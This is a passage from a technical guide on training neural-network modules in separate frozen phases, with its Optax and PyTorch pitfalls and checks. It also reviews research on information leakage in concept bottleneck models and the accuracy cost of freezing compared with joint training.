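Flax's *Transfer learning*, a guide for a neural-network library built on JAX, lists three ways to train parts of a model separately: stop-gradients, requesting gradients for only some parameters, and different optimisers for different parameters. For most purposes it recommends the last, using an Optax function called `multi_transform`. The corresponding function in current Optax documentation is `partition`:

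```python
labels = {'g': 'train', 'f': 'freeze'}
opt = optax.partition(
    {'train': optax.adamw(1e-3), 'freeze': optax.set_to_zero()},
    labels)
```

Optax applies each optimiser only to parameters with the matching label, so AdamW never handles f. The other branch, `set_to_zero`, gives each of its parameters an update of zero. According to the Optax documentation, if the whole training step is compiled as one function, the compiler will generally drop the calculations that the zero updates make unnecessary. A shorter form, `selective_transform`, does the same with a mask in which `True` means "freeze".

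Two other functions with similar names are easier to misuse. The first, `optax.freeze`, sets updates to zero wherever its mask is `True`. Its place in a chain of operations is important:

```python
mask = {'g': False, 'f': True}
optax.chain(optax.freeze(mask), optax.adamw(1e-3))   # f still moves
optax.chain(optax.adamw(1e-3), optax.freeze(mask))   # f stays fixed
```

In the first chain, AdamW receives zero gradients for f, then adds momentum and weight decay. In the second, `freeze` removes AdamW's update to f.

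The function `optax.masked` uses the opposite convention, in which `True` means "apply the optimiser here". It passes all other updates through unchanged, as Optax documents. If a programmer uses it to apply Adam to g alone, Optax adds f's raw gradient directly to f's weights, without the learning rate or the minus sign needed to reduce the loss. In the scalar network, v has a gradient of −16, so it would jump from 1 to −15 in one step and take the output from 2 to about −30. An error this large is easy to see, but with small gradients the updates to f would push the loss up more slowly, and the fault could look like ordinary bad training.

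### State that changes without a gradient

Batch normalisation is the most common example. During training, it rescales each value in a layer using the mean and variance of the current batch, and keeps running averages of both for later use. PyTorch stores these averages as buffers, which are saved with the model but are not parameters. By default, each forward pass in training mode replaces a tenth of the old average with the new batch's value. If a frozen module has a stored mean of 0 and the new phase's data have a mean of 2, the stored mean reaches 1.30 after ten batches and 1.99 after fifty.

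None of the module's weights have changed, but it now gives different outputs for the same input. If f was training at the time, part of any change in the score may come from g adapting to the new data. To prevent this, the programmer has to put g in evaluation mode, where batch normalisation uses its stored averages without updating them. If updating the averages for new data would be useful, it is better to do that first, as a separate step, and measure the score before f starts to train.

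Evaluation mode also turns off dropout, which sets random values to zero during training. If dropout stays on at the interface with a rate of a half, PyTorch turns a value of 1 into either 0 or 2, so f has to learn from noisy inputs even though the module stays the same. Noise can help, and Castillo-Bolado and colleagues meant it to help their list-sorting modules, but the designer should choose its form and amount.

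PyTorch controls gradients and evaluation mode separately. Its documentation warns that inference mode, a stricter kind of no-gradient block, does not turn on evaluation mode, and neither do `no_grad` and `requires_grad_(False)`. A reply in the forum thread *'model.eval()' vs 'with torch.no_grad()'* points out that evaluation mode does not turn off gradients. A frozen f can therefore run in evaluation mode while g learns from gradients passed back through it.

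The setting is also easy to undo by accident. The question in another forum thread, *Correct way to freeze a part of a model*, is how to keep a frozen inner module in evaluation mode when the script calls `train()` on the whole model, since that call switches every module inside it back to training mode. One solution is to override the call:

```python
class Network(nn.Module):
    # g and f defined as usual
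    def train(self, mode=True):
        super().train(mode)
        self.g.eval()
        return self
```

Flax keeps batch-normalisation averages in `batch_stats`, a collection separate from the parameters, so an Optax mask over the parameters does not affect them. The frozen module needs to run with its stored averages, and the training step must not write new ones for it.

**Weight averages.** Many training scripts keep a second copy of the model for testing, whose weights are a running average of the recent ones. Wang and colleagues use a decay of 0.9999, so each update closes one ten-thousandth of the gap between the average and the current weight. If the average still covered a frozen module, the 10,000 updates in their second stage would close only 63 per cent of the gap. The module would stay constant in the model being trained, but it would change throughout the stage in the copy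 used for testing. To avoid this, the programmer can choose one version of the module when its phase ends, copy its weights into both models, and leave the module out of the averaging from then on.

**Tied weights.** Two modules can share a set of weights. Language models often do this with their embedding and output layers. In PyTorch, a shared parameter has only one `requires_grad` flag, so the last call decides. In the fragment that prepares a phase for g above, f is frozen first and g unfrozen second, which would unfreeze any weights they share. This line finds them:

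```python
shared = {id(p) for p in g.parameters()} & {id(p) for p in f.parameters()}
```

If the set is not empty, the designer has to give each module its own copy of the weights or decide which module they belong to. Otherwise the claim that "only g changed" cannot be true.

**Gradient clipping.** Many scripts prevent very large updates by scaling down all gradients when their combined size, or norm, exceeds a threshold. Both *ZeroMAG* and Wang use a threshold of 1. If a script excludes f from the optimiser but still computes its gradients, f can affect how g learns. Suppose the threshold is 3, g's gradient has a norm of 3 and f's has a norm of 4. Their combined norm is 5, so clipping reduces the norm of g's gradient to 1.8, although g's gradient alone would not have been clipped.

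This can get worse over a phase. An optimiser that holds only g's parameters also clears only g's gradients. If `requires_grad` is still on for f, PyTorch adds each new gradient for f to the old ones, and the total may keep growing. With simple gradient descent, g then learns more and more slowly. Adam is less sensitive, because a constant scaling of the gradient cancels out in m/√s, but changes in scale between steps still affect it. The remedy is to turn off f's gradients and clip only g's:

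```python
torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_(g.parameters(), 1.0)
```

In Optax, the equivalent is to put the clipping inside the "train" branch of `partition`.

### Checking that the freeze held

There are enough ways for a freeze to fail that it is safer to compare the module before and after the phase than to trust the settings. Haiku's *Training a subset of parameters*, a notebook for another JAX library, trains part of a small network and then plots the parameters to confirm that the frozen layer still has its initial values. A plot would reveal a large change but could easily miss a weight that had moved by 0.009. An exact comparison takes little more code. For a phase in which g is frozen, it looks like this in PyTorch:

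```python
def snapshot(module):
    stored = [*module.named_parameters(), *module.named_buffers()]
    return {name: t.detach().clone() for name, t in stored}

def run_fixed(module, inputs):
    module.eval()
    with torch.no_grad():
        return module(inputs).clone()

before, out_before = snapshot(g), run_fixed(g, fixed_inputs)
train_phase()
after, out_after = snapshot(g), run_fixed(g, fixed_inputs)

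changed = [n for n in before if not torch.equal(before[n], after[n])]
assert not changed, changed
assert torch.equal(out_before, out_after)
```

The `clone()` call is essential because, according to the PyTorch documentation, a detached tensor shares its storage with the original. Without `clone()`, the "before" snapshot would change along with the live weights, and the comparison would always pass. JAX arrays cannot be changed in place, so in JAX it is enough to keep the old parameters and `batch_stats` and compare them with the new ones using `jnp.array_equal`.

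The comparison should be exact. PyTorch's `allclose` accepts relative differences of about one part in 100,000, which is also how much AdamW shrinks a weight per step with default settings, so a one-step test could miss weight decay. `torch.equal` allows no tolerance. The only difference in stored bits that it does not detect is between 0 and −0, which can be caught by comparing the raw bits as integers.

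According to PyTorch's documentation, calling `bfloat16()` on a module converts its parameters and buffers in place. This format keeps only two or three significant digits, so the conversion can change a weight by up to 0.4 per cent. The first snapshot should therefore come after the conversion. If the weights themselves are in bfloat16, rounding removes a decay of 0.01 per cent per step, so a faulty freeze could pass a test in that format and then fail in a full-precision run.

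Comparing outputs on fixed inputs catches changes that the snapshot misses, such as a change to a value stored in the module but not registered as a buffer. The inputs have to go directly into the frozen module. If g is training and f is frozen, the test needs stored interface values for f, because f(g(x)) will change as g learns. The hardware and batch size should also stay the same, since adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If all parameters and buffers match and the outputs differ only slightly, rounding is the likely cause. Running the module twice in a row on the same inputs will often show whether it is.

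Neither comparison detects dropout during the phase, because it leaves nothing behind in the module and the test itself switches to evaluation mode. A line inside the training loop can check for it:

```python
assert not any(m.training for m in g.modules())
```

A script in which nothing trains will pass all these checks. If a misplaced `detach()` has cut off the module that was meant to learn, the frozen module will still be unchanged. The routine should therefore also confirm that the training module's parameters have changed and that they have nonzero gradients after the first `backward()`. Weight decay can move a module with zero gradients, so changed parameters alone don't show that it is learning. Some zero gradients are normal at first. Wang, for instance, initialises the last layer of each adapter to zero, which blocks gradients to the layer before it until the first update, so the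 gradient check is worth repeating a few steps later.

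## Concept bottleneck models trained independently, in sequence and jointly

A frozen module can pass every check on its weights and still send the next module more information than the designer intended. Concept bottleneck models are useful for studying this because researchers can train the same two modules in three ways and compare the results. As in the knee x-ray network, g predicts concepts and f predicts the answer from those concepts alone. The concepts are properties that people have labelled, such as the wing colour of a bird in a photograph.

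### Three objectives for the same two modules

As before, x is the input, c the concept labels and y the answer. Write L_C for the loss on the concepts, added up over all of them, and L_Y for the loss on the answer. Independent training fits each module to true labels:

g = argmin Σ L_C(g(x), c)

f = argmin Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

The two modules first meet at test time, when g's estimates take the place of the true labels. Sequential training, as described earlier, produces g in the same way but fits f to g's outputs:

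f = argmin Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses, with a weight λ on the concept loss:

f, g = argmin Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) ]

If λ is zero, the concept labels have no effect and joint training produces an ordinary network, which Koh and colleagues call the standard model. As λ grows without limit, the concept loss alone determines g and f has to adapt to it, so joint training becomes sequential training. No value of λ gives independent training, because its f learns from different inputs. Since g has the same objective in independent and sequential training, any systematic difference between them must come from f.

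For a yes-or-no concept, g first computes a logit, which can be any real number, and then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2.2 to 0.9. In Koh and colleagues' bird models, f's training inputs are concept labels of exactly 0 or 1 in independent training, but g's logits in sequential and joint training.

### Results on birds and knees

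Koh and colleagues compared the methods in 2020 on two tasks. One was the arthritis grading already described, with 36,369 examples. The other was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, with 112 attributes, such as beak shape, as concepts. The attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the attributes that most birds of that species had.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes | Error in knee grade | Error in knee features |
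|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

(The knee errors are root mean square errors. The standard model has no concept outputs, so its concept errors come from linear probes.)

On both tasks, the results of independent and sequential training differed by less than the variation between runs. On the knee task, sequential and joint training gave the same error in the grade, slightly below the standard model's. The bottleneck did not increase the error there, probably because radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade. On the bird task, joint training had an error rate about four percentage points lower than the other two methods, which removed most of the difference from the standard model.

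It is less clear why joint training did so. Each species has its own profile of attributes, so getting every attribute right would be enough to identify every bird. But with an attribute error of 3.4 per cent, g gets nearly four of the 112 attributes wrong in an average photograph, and joint training reduced that only to about three and a half. It may have corrected the attributes that matter most for telling species apart, or it may have led g to encode extra information about the species in the exact values of its outputs. Concept accuracy cannot distinguish these explanations, because it measures only whether each output is on the correct side of the threshold.

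### Reading the class from the decimals

Suppose half the pictures in a collection show birds, the other half show aeroplanes, and the only concept is "has wings". The correct label is 1 for every picture, so a module given only the labels can do no better than chance at predicting the class. If g outputs 0.9 for every bird and 0.8 for every aeroplane, both values count as "has wings" and g has a concept accuracy of 100 per cent. But f can classify every picture correctly by predicting "bird" above 0.85 and "aeroplane" below it. This is information leakage, because g's outputs reveal the class even though the concept labels do not.

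In joint training, g can reduce the total loss by creating that difference. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the loss is −ln p when g outputs p for a concept that is present. If g outputs 0.9 for every picture, the average concept loss is 0.105. Lowering the output to 0.8 for the aeroplanes raises it to 0.164, an increase of 0.059. The answer loss can then fall from 0.693, the loss from guessing between two classes, almost to zero. The total loss can therefore fall for any λ below about 12. Koh and colleagues used 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds.

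Raising λ may not help if f receives logits. Outputs of 0.999 and 0.99 have concept losses of only 0.001 and 0.010, but their logits, 6.9 and 4.6, are further apart than the logits of 0.9 and 0.8, which are 2.2 and 1.4.

Sequential training removes the reward, since g learns only from concept labels. But g may still be less certain about aeroplanes, perhaps because most of the wings it trained on had feathers. Freezing g would then preserve its outputs of 0.9 and 0.8, and f would learn the same cut-off at 0.85 from them. In this case f can still infer the class from g's outputs, even though g learned nothing from the answers.

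Independent training prevents this because f is not trained on g's decimals. Every training input is 1, and half of them are labelled "bird", so f cannot learn a code in which 0.8 means "aeroplane". At test time g's decimals may still shift f's output a little, but rounding them before they reach f removes this effect.

### The findings of 2021 and 2022

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, describe a case very close to the wings example. The task is to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the two concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data set contains no 4s or 5s, so both true labels are always 0 and carry no information about the answer. Even so, soft concepts (probabilities or other continuous values) predict the answer better than hard ones, which can only be 0 or 1. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does,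 so even very small probabilities can help to tell digits apart.

Mahinpei and colleagues attribute the problem to the flexibility of soft values. Sequential models, like joint ones, pass on soft values, so freezing the concept module doesn't remove the cause.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) repeated the test on artificial data sets designed so that the concepts carry no information about the answer. A standard bottleneck model with soft concepts still reached high accuracy, but with hard concepts the accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing.

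Even when g predicts a concept correctly, it may not be using the part of the input that the concept describes. Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced concept predictions back to the input and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. For instance, if black wings and a certain head shape go together in the training pictures, g might predict "black wings" correctly by detecting the head shape rather than the wing colour.

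### Measuring leakage

Most measures of leakage use mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a learned concept ĉᵢ carries more information about the answer than its true label cᵢ does. In interconcept leakage, it carries more information about another concept. In the simplest form, each is a difference:

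concepts-task leakage = I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)

interconcept leakage = I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

In the wings example, the true label is always 1, so it has no mutual information with anything. The learned value reveals whether the picture shows a bird, so the concepts-task leakage is one bit. If "has feathers" is a second concept, the learned value for wings also reveals whether the bird has feathers, so the interconcept leakage is one bit too. Parisini and colleagues find that interconcept leakage usually harms interpretability less than concepts-task leakage. It may even help the model, since information about one concept can correct a mistake in another.

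These differences treat concepts one at a time, so they can miss information that appears only in combination, as with the exclusive-or function. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure the whole set at once. Their quantity is the information that the soft concepts add about the answer once the hard ones are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

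where H is the remaining uncertainty. For the wings it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. With many continuous concepts, researchers can only estimate any of these quantities, and the estimate depends on the method they use.

The shuffled-concept test avoids that difficulty. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, retrained models after assigning each image the concept labels of another image chosen at random. The labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but are unrelated to the image or its class. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 1 per cent on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures of 100 kinds of object, labelled with 892 concepts.

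A model with hard concepts scored 1.0 per cent. Park's own model, which also uses hard concepts but represents how they occur together, scored the same. A "stochastic" model, which represents those dependencies differently, scored 5.0 per cent. A label-free model scored 65.3 per cent, about the same as the 64.8 per cent it scored with the real concepts.

That last result is the clearest evidence here that training in sequence does not prevent leakage. The label-free model has a frozen image encoder. Its concept layer learns to match scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture fits a piece of text. A linear answer module is trained only afterwards, on the layer's continuous outputs, so the answers never influence the concepts. But the method rescales every concept output to a standard spread before the answer module receives it. With shuffled labels, the outputs presumably vary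 very little from picture to picture, and the rescaling magnifies that variation. Together, 892 such outputs can describe a picture well even if none of them represents a meaningful concept.

A second test supports this explanation. When Park corrected 50 randomly chosen concepts in models trained on the real ones, accuracy rose from 62.0 to 64.0 per cent for the hard model and fell from 64.8 to 61.2 per cent for the label-free one. Correct values should have helped the label-free model if its answer module relied on what the concepts mean. However, the shuffled test measures how much a design can leak when its labels are useless, and a model with informative labels may leak less.

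### What rounding the concepts can and cannot do

Hard concepts are the simplest remedy, and in Park's main experiments they cost little accuracy:

| Data set | Soft concepts | Hard concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 38.0% |

Park trained both modules of each model together, so a hard interface can limit leakage without a freeze.

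Rounding discards legitimate information. If g gives a probability of 0.55 that an x-ray shows a bone spur, f should rely on that less than on a probability of 0.99, but rounding makes the two identical. To keep some of this uncertainty, the 2022 experiments ran g several times with random units disabled, rounded each result and averaged the predictions. This recovered accuracy on data where uncertainty about the concepts mattered, while accuracy stayed near chance on the data with uninformative concepts. Averaging unrounded results instead brought back the leakage.

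Parisini and colleagues hold that hard models cannot leak by definition, because g learns without the answers and passes on only binary values. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the concepts take. The pattern of g's mistakes, for example, could leak information. Suppose g recognises the wings of every bird but misses those of one aeroplane in five. After rounding, a 0 always means "aeroplane", and an f that trains on these outputs can get 60 per cent right instead of 50. With ten such concepts, each 90 per cent accurate and failing independently of the others, f can get about 95 per cent right, even though g passes on only 0s and 1s.

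An f trained on the true labels never sees g's mistakes and so cannot learn to use them. Combining independent training with rounding the concepts at test time therefore gives the cleanest attribution. On Koh and colleagues' two tasks, independent training was about as accurate as sequential training, although those models did not round their concepts. The disadvantage of independent training is that f cannot adapt to g's mistakes, as it can in sequential training.

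### Was there ever a bottleneck?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual objective is missing a term. The concept loss requires each interface value to contain enough information to predict its concept, but nothing limits it to that information. In the worst case, an interface value could encode the whole input and still have a perfect concept loss.

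This also undermines interventions, in which a person corrects a concept and lets f recompute the answer. If f receives logits, the correct logit for a concept that is certainly present is infinite, so in practice researchers use the 95th percentile of the values seen in the data, or the 5th percentile for an absent concept. Overwriting the logit also erases or changes any other information it carried, so the correction has side effects. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase the number of wrong answers.

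Their remedy is to penalise any variation in an interface value that its concept label does not explain. For a yes-or-no concept, they pull the value towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and they add random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the wings example, g could still output 3.1 for birds and 2.9 for aeroplanes. The penalty, half the squared distance from 3, would be only 0.005, but with the noise f could tell the classes apart only 54 per cent of the time. Outputs of 5 and 1 would raise that to about 98 per cent, at a penalty of 2 for every picture. Leaking is still possible, but leaking more reliably incurs a larger penalty, and the weight on the penalty determines whether the gain in accuracy outweighs it.

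One of their tests uses Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of an object in a coloured room. The task is to name the object's shape. The concepts omit floor colour, wall colour and orientation, and the properties they cover are of little help in predicting shape. Leakage here is the percentage of uncertainty about an omitted property that the interface removes, beyond what the true concept labels remove.

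| Model | Leakage about floor and wall colour | Leakage about orientation | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.5 | 42.7 | 100% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1 | 20.6 | 100% |
| With a weak penalty | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100% |
| With a medium penalty | 0.2 | 0.0 | 32.2% |
| With a strong penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.1% |

The ordinary concept bottleneck classifies every shape correctly from concepts that contain little information about shape, so nearly all its accuracy must come from leakage. The same is true of the model with the weak penalty, although its measured leakage is close to zero. Variants that pass on only binary concepts scored 29.7 per cent, which is roughly the accuracy the concepts alone can support. The leakage measure tests for colours and orientation, but the weakly penalised model can pass on the shape without them, so a low score does not rule out leakage of the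 answer.

The orientation column shows that the ordinary bottleneck kept some information about orientation. No loss rewarded this, because orientation helps with neither the concepts nor the answer. Freezing g therefore removes the incentive to leak, but g can still carry information that no loss rewarded it for keeping.

The effects were smaller on photographs. With about half of the bird attributes as concepts, the strongest penalty reduced leakage from 3.8 to 2.4 and task accuracy from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, leakage fell only from 18.5 to 17.6 and task accuracy from 73.8 to 70.5 per cent. Concept accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point on either dataset. Almudévar and colleagues accept lower task accuracy in exchange for relying less on information outside the concepts, and acknowledge that removing this information completely is difficult when images vary a lot.

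### The case for leakage

Researchers disagree about whether leakage should be eliminated. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is often necessary and that trying to eliminate it leads to impractical models. If the concepts leave out something the answer depends on, a model that uses only those concepts has to be inaccurate. For example, it cannot reliably recognise reptiles if nobody labelled scales. Experts rarely know in advance every concept a task will need or have the money to label them all. Concepts generated by other AI models don't fill the gap, because networks built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones.

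Espinosa Zarlenga therefore separates benign leakage from the harmful kind. Split each learned concept into a part that represents the concept and a remainder, and write R for all the remainders together. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that R supplies what the concepts lack:

I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

The second, localisation, is that the information about each concept stays in the part that changes when someone corrects that concept. A correction then has the intended effect and leaves the rest unchanged.

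To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term to joint training. The term is the error in the answer when every concept is set to its true value and the remainder is left as g produced it. With an infinite weight on this term and no remainder, the method becomes independent training. The term directly rewards only sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation follows because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and using the true concept where it already appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

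The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. One model was trained with the new term and had 500 extra unlabeled interface values, through which information can easily bypass the concepts. It was compared with an independently trained model that had only the 22 concepts.

| | Leaky model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept score (ROC-AUC) | 93.7 | 93.9 |

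(ROC-AUC is the probability, here in per cent, that a picture with the concept gets a higher score than one without it.)

Correcting concepts still improved the leaky model's answers. To see whether it used the concepts in the same way as the independent model, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five interface values with the largest weights for each species. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models with different random starts. Without the new term, the overlap was 2.01. The term also made a network with no concept loss respond to corrections. The values that the researcher overwrote during training came to predict their concepts with a ROC-AUC of about 81.

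These results answer two common objections, that leakage always spoils interventions and that leaky models use concepts differently. Espinosa Zarlenga responds to the more general complaint that leakage makes a model uninterpretable by noting that critics rarely define interpretability precisely enough to test the claim. A partial explanation is also useful, and a model without leakage cannot explain more than its incomplete concepts allow.

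The paper acknowledges that several leaky models hardly responded to corrections when the concept set was incomplete, until they were trained with the new term. It also acknowledges that nobody can yet optimise localisation directly in most designs. Leakage may also make interventions less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of data and help a model learn misleading shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga considers these risks legitimate but not specific to concept models.

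The comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it looks. Concept values lie between 0 and 1, but the 500 extra values are unbounded, so a small weight on a large value can affect the answer more than a large weight on a concept. Many small contributions can also add up. The leaky model must have got much of its 26-point advantage from information outside the 22 concepts, and a ranking of the five largest weights is little help in finding where that information enters.

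The defence is persuasive for someone who only needs accurate answers that respond to corrections. Attribution requires more, because in any leaky model, benign or not, f doesn't decide from the concepts alone. But a separate set of extra values is easier to deal with than information encoded in the decimals of the concept values, since a researcher can disable the extra values and measure how much accuracy is lost. A designer could also train them in their own phase, by first training g on concept labels and f on true concepts, then freezing both and training a third module to correct the remaining errors from the raw input. Any accuracy gained in that phase would come from the third module, and the concepts would keep their meaning.

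### Leakage between the parts of an object

Many concepts, such as beak colour, describe one part of an object, and designers often try to tie each concept to its part. They run the picture through a pretrained vision transformer, which divides it into patches and mixes information among all of them, and then pick out the features at the beak's location. This assumes that those features mostly describe the beak.

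Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested that assumption on frozen pretrained models. They trained linear classifiers to predict attributes of each part, first from features of the correct part and then from features of the others. The difference between the two scores, the part specificity, should be large if the features are local and close to zero if the other parts' features predict the attributes equally well.

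A low score can also occur without leakage, because the colours of a bird's head and wings are correlated. The researchers therefore compared ordinary late masking, which separates the parts after information from the whole picture has been mixed, with early masking, which lets patches exchange information only within their own part. In DINOv3, one of the newest models they tested, part specificity on birds was 0.019 with late masking and 0.070 with early masking. On photographs of faces, it was 0.036 with late masking and 0.266 with early masking. The difference between the two scores measures the leakage. It appeared in all seven models that allowed the comparison, though in one of them it was small on birds (0.033 against 0.040).

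Aniraj and colleagues also examined chest x-rays, where a model might detect a disease from a drainage tube instead of the affected tissue. They recorded how often the part that best predicted a finding overlapped with the area a radiologist had marked for it. For a model pretrained on chest x-rays, early masking raised the overlap rate from 53 to 62 per cent.

Their remedy is a network with two stages. The first finds the parts, and the second processes each part separately from the original picture. When the two stages trained together on x-rays, the result depended on the kind of mask:

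| Network | Overlap with the marked area |
|---|---|
| One stage | 58% |
| Two stages, soft masks | 28% |
| Two stages, hard masks | 56% |
| Two stages, hard masks forward and soft masks for the gradient | 76% |

Soft masks let a little of the rest of the picture through, and the network used it, much as f uses the decimals of a soft concept. Hard masks stopped that but also blocked the training signal that the first stage needed to learn better masks. The last version uses a stop-gradient to keep the values passing forward strictly separated while the first stage still learns from the second. It performed best, which suggests that soft masks do harm through the values they let forward rather than the gradients they let back.

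In a network trained in frozen phases, this kind of leakage is present before the first phase begins. If the designer trains a beak module on a frozen pretrained encoder's features at the beak, the module may learn to predict beak colour from the legs. All the new learning will be in the beak module, and its labels may be correct, but it will fail on a bird whose legs and beak don't match in the usual way. Early masking avoids the problem but requires roughly twice as much computation.

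## The accuracy cost compared with joint training

Freezing a module keeps it at its intended function even when the task would be easier if the module did something else. Two numbers are enough to show the cost. Let module a have its own loss, (a − 1)², so that its intended value is 1. Module b then trains on the task loss

L(a, b) = (ab − 2)² + (b − 1)²

With a frozen at 1, the first term is zero only at b = 2 and the second only at b = 1. The best compromise is b = 1.5, which leaves a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Joint training on L can also change a, so it reaches a loss of zero at a = 2, b = 1, where a is twice its intended value.

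For any frozen value of a, the best b is (2a + 1)/(a² + 1), and the remaining loss is

(a − 2)²/(a² + 1)

The penalty for freezing therefore depends on how far the intended value is from the value that suits the task. If the designer had wanted a = 1.9, the penalty for freezing it there would have been only 0.002.

Alternating phases remove the cost, but they also undo the purpose of the freeze if both modules train on the task loss:

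| Phase | a | b | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a on its own loss, then b on the task | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Train a on the task | 1.33 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Train b | 1.33 | 1.32 | 0.16 |
| Train a | 1.52 | 1.32 | 0.10 |
| Train b | 1.52 | 1.22 | 0.07 |
| After many more phases | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Adding a's own loss to joint training, with a weight λ, gives a result between those of phased and joint training. At λ = 1, a ends at about 1.32 and the task loss at 0.17, so moving a third of the way from 1 to 2 removes two-thirds of the extra task loss. At λ = 10, a ends at 1.06 and the task loss at 0.41. No finite λ keeps a at exactly 1, because a's own loss is flat there while the task loss falls at a rate of 1.5 per unit of a. The same holds for any module at the minimum of its own loss, unless the task gradient for that module is zero.

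Every solution available to training in frozen phases is also available to joint training, so joint training's lowest possible training loss is never higher. A network trained in frozen phases may still score better because joint training missed its best solution, or because its lower training loss didn't carry over to new data. Often the two networks also differed in data, compute or tuning.

### Frozen and joint training side by side

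In the best-controlled comparison, *Why Freeze the Encoder?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted friendships on Brightkite, a location-sharing network with 58,228 users. An encoder turns each user's check-in history into a list of numbers, and a graph network combines the numbers of connected users to score possible friendships. The encoder first learned to fill in hidden check-ins. The researchers then used the same data and settings for two runs, freezing the encoder in one and continuing to update it along with the graph network in the other.

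In *Behavior-Grounded Lane Representation Learning for Multi-Task Traffic Digital Twins*, Tamaru, Li and Ran (2026) trained an encoder to recognise lanes with the same role, such as the leftmost lane, across 16 roadside cameras. They then trained a second module to detect unusual traffic from the encoder's output, either with the encoder frozen or with both modules training together.

*Generating Graphs for a Reason* (Teufel, Binz and Friederich, 2026) freezes a generator of artificial graphs and separately trains two small adapters, one to steer it towards a requested property value and the other towards a requested structural motif. The adapters work together only when the generator is used. The alternative is a generator trained from scratch on both requests at once.

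*SpikeWorld* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a shared core on sound, images, text and video. It froze the core while an action module learned to predict the results of a simulated robot's commands, then updated both together.

| Study | Measure | Frozen | Joint | Difference in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Ranking of true friends (higher is better) | 76.8 | 87.4 | Joint training took 2.2 times as long per pass |
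| Tamaru and colleagues | Accuracy at detecting unusual traffic | 82.1% | 97.9% | Only the joint encoder learned from unusual traffic |
| Teufel and colleagues | Graphs that met both requests | 28% | 36% | The joint version trained the whole generator |
| Yu and colleagues | Error in predicted results (lower is better) | 0.146 | 0.121 | The joint version had 200 extra updates |

The friendship score is the mean reciprocal rank multiplied by 100. Each true friend is ranked against 100 randomly chosen strangers, and the score averages 1 divided by the friend's rank. The main results of Chen and colleagues show a gap of 23.6 points (68.6 against 92.2), but the joint version there started from random weights and used its own settings, so freezing was not the only difference. In the matched experiment, the gap was 10.6 points, less than half as large.

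On a different task, detecting fraudulent reviewers, the best joint model beat the best frozen one by about 2 to 6 points, depending on the product category. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the text of a user's own reviews, which is informative even without the graph. The models again differed in more than freezing, since the frozen one averaged each user's reviews while the joint one processed them in order, together with the ratings.

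In the traffic study, accuracy with the frozen encoder levelled off near 81 per cent after about 25 passes through the data. With joint training, it kept rising to around 97 per cent by pass 75. A simple method based on traffic statistics such as average speed, with no learned encoder, scored 87.5 per cent. The frozen encoder was worse than no encoder, probably because it had learned to describe a lane's permanent role and ignore temporary changes in traffic.

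Joint training also made the encoder better at its original job, reducing the average error in matching a lane's position across the road from 0.013 to 0.004. However, Tamaru and colleagues created the training anomalies artificially, by slowing vehicles down, deleting some of their tracks or shifting them sideways. The joint encoder could adapt to those changes, so its advantage may be smaller on real incidents.

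The two graph adapters work well alone. The property adapter met 96 per cent of requests for a property and the motif adapter 75 per cent of requests for a motif, but together they managed only 54 and 50 per cent. The method adds up the changes that each adapter would make by itself:

log q = log p + w₁(log p₁ − log p) + w₂(log p₂ − log p)

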